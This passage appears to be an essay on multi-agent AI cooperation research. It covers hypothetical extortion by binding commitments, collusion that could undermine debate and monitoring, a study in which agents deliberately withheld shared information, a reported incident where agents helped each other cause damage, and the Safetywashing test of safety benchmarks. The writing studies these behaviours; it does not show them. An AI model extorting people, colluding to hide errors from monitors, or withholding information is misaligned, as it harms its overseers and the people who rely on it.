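Agents need many of the same skills to cooperate as to harm each other. An agent that understands what another wants can find a deal that suits both, or work out which lie the other will believe. It can also use persuasion to settle a dispute or to win support for a bad bargain.

The ability to make commitments is a less obvious example. Suppose an agent threatens to destroy a database worth $100 to its owner unless the owner pays $50, and destroying it would cost the agent $5. The owner can refuse if the agent has no way to bind itself, because carrying out the threat would cost the agent $5 and gain it nothing. But if the agent can bind itself irrevocably, the owner does better to pay $50 than to lose $100. The same ability would let an honest buyer make a binding promise to pay after delivery, which would give a seller who trusted it reason to send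 the goods. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists threats and extortion among the problems of commitment, and suggests limiting the power to commit as one remedy.

Collusion could also undermine debate and monitoring, because models that were very good at cooperating might hide each other's mistakes.

Critch saw the same problem in the multi-agent research that seemed most likely to help. If separately trained agents learned to cooperate despite competing interests, people would be less likely to suffer from conflicts between fleets of machines. But the agents might also cooperate in ways that excluded people, who could gradually lose influence.

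### Willingness and skill

One reply is that researchers can focus on improvements that help cooperation more than deception or collusion. This works only if an agent's willingness to cooperate is at least partly separate from its skill, and some evidence suggests that it is.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies. Sharing was free and didn't affect the sharer's own earnings, and they told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. The best policy was to ask for missing information, share when asked and submit each finished task. An ideal group completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

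To find out why real groups fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. If software makes all the requests, a low score suggests that the agents aren't sharing. If software does all the sharing, a low score suggests that they don't know how to ask for information or finish the work. These are some of the results, as a share of the ideal score:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
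|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 was evidently able to do the work but often didn't share. The written reasoning of agents in the weaker groups also contained deliberate decisions to withhold information. However, o3-mini's results show that the method doesn't cleanly separate inability from unwillingness. With nothing automated, o3-mini answered nearly 95% of requests, yet its score fell by two thirds when software made the requests. It may have handled the automatic requests badly for some reason other than unwillingness.

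A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the scores of models that lacked competence. A developer could therefore make agents more willing to share without making them more persuasive.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also found that tendencies can vary separately, since models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when they bargained. Among 25 models, the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than model size, generation or reasoning ability. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. Training choices therefore seem to affect cooperation a great deal.

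But willingness to help is not always good. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents readily helped each other, which made the damage worse. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, who helped to investigate the incident, told Axios that better security alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. On this view, developers need to change agents' motives as well as what they can do. Agents should help with authorised work and refuse to help with cheating, which is harder to achieve than general helpfulness.

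Research on institutions may be safer than research on social skill. Verified identities, readable messages and penalties for broken agreements can support cooperation without making any agent better at manipulation. These measures still need careful design, because a system that enforces agreements could also enforce the agreements of a cartel.

### Applying the Safetywashing test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond general capability. They gave each model a capability score, using the single combination of 12 ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on the safety benchmark. They count a correlation below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models, scored so that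 higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −50% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 62% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 89% |

By this standard, the evidence for a safety benefit from the consensus game and Nash learning is weak. Most of the consensus game's benchmarks measured knowledge or reasoning, and TruthfulQA scores, which sound closer to safety, correlate strongly with capability. Nash learning's results came from preferences between answers, much like Chatbot Arena's.

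Ren and colleagues also criticise scalable oversight because researchers often test it on GPQA and QuALITY. They argue that many oversight methods are repackaged ways to make models more capable. This argument is overstated when applied to debate. Suppose a weak judge answers 60% of questions correctly alone and 75% after hearing two fixed models debate. The debaters are no more capable than before, so the 15-point gain measures better supervision, even if scores on the questions correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues accept similar reasoning about one measure of calibration, which mostly tracks accuracy across different models but may still be useful for comparing techniques on the same model. Their criticism is stronger when developers use debate to train models, because a better training signal can also make a model more capable.

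Work on cooperation benchmarks looks more like safety research, because scores on them seem to depend less on general capability. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 8% between group performance and capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. But they tested only eight models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −70% to 70%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. This is further evidence that cooperation doesn't automatically improve with capability.

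Cooperation scores can also change for reasons unrelated to incentives. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number doesn't change which choice is best, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it changed how often models cooperated. The effect differed between models and languages, so a benchmark that uses only one scale could give a misleading ranking.

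The test also can't measure whether a line of research sped up AI, which is the main criticism of the work on games and reasoning. A low correlation with capability shows only that a benchmark measures something else, not that a high-scoring system is safe. For example, agents that kept every promise to fix prices would look very cooperative even though they were harming buyers.
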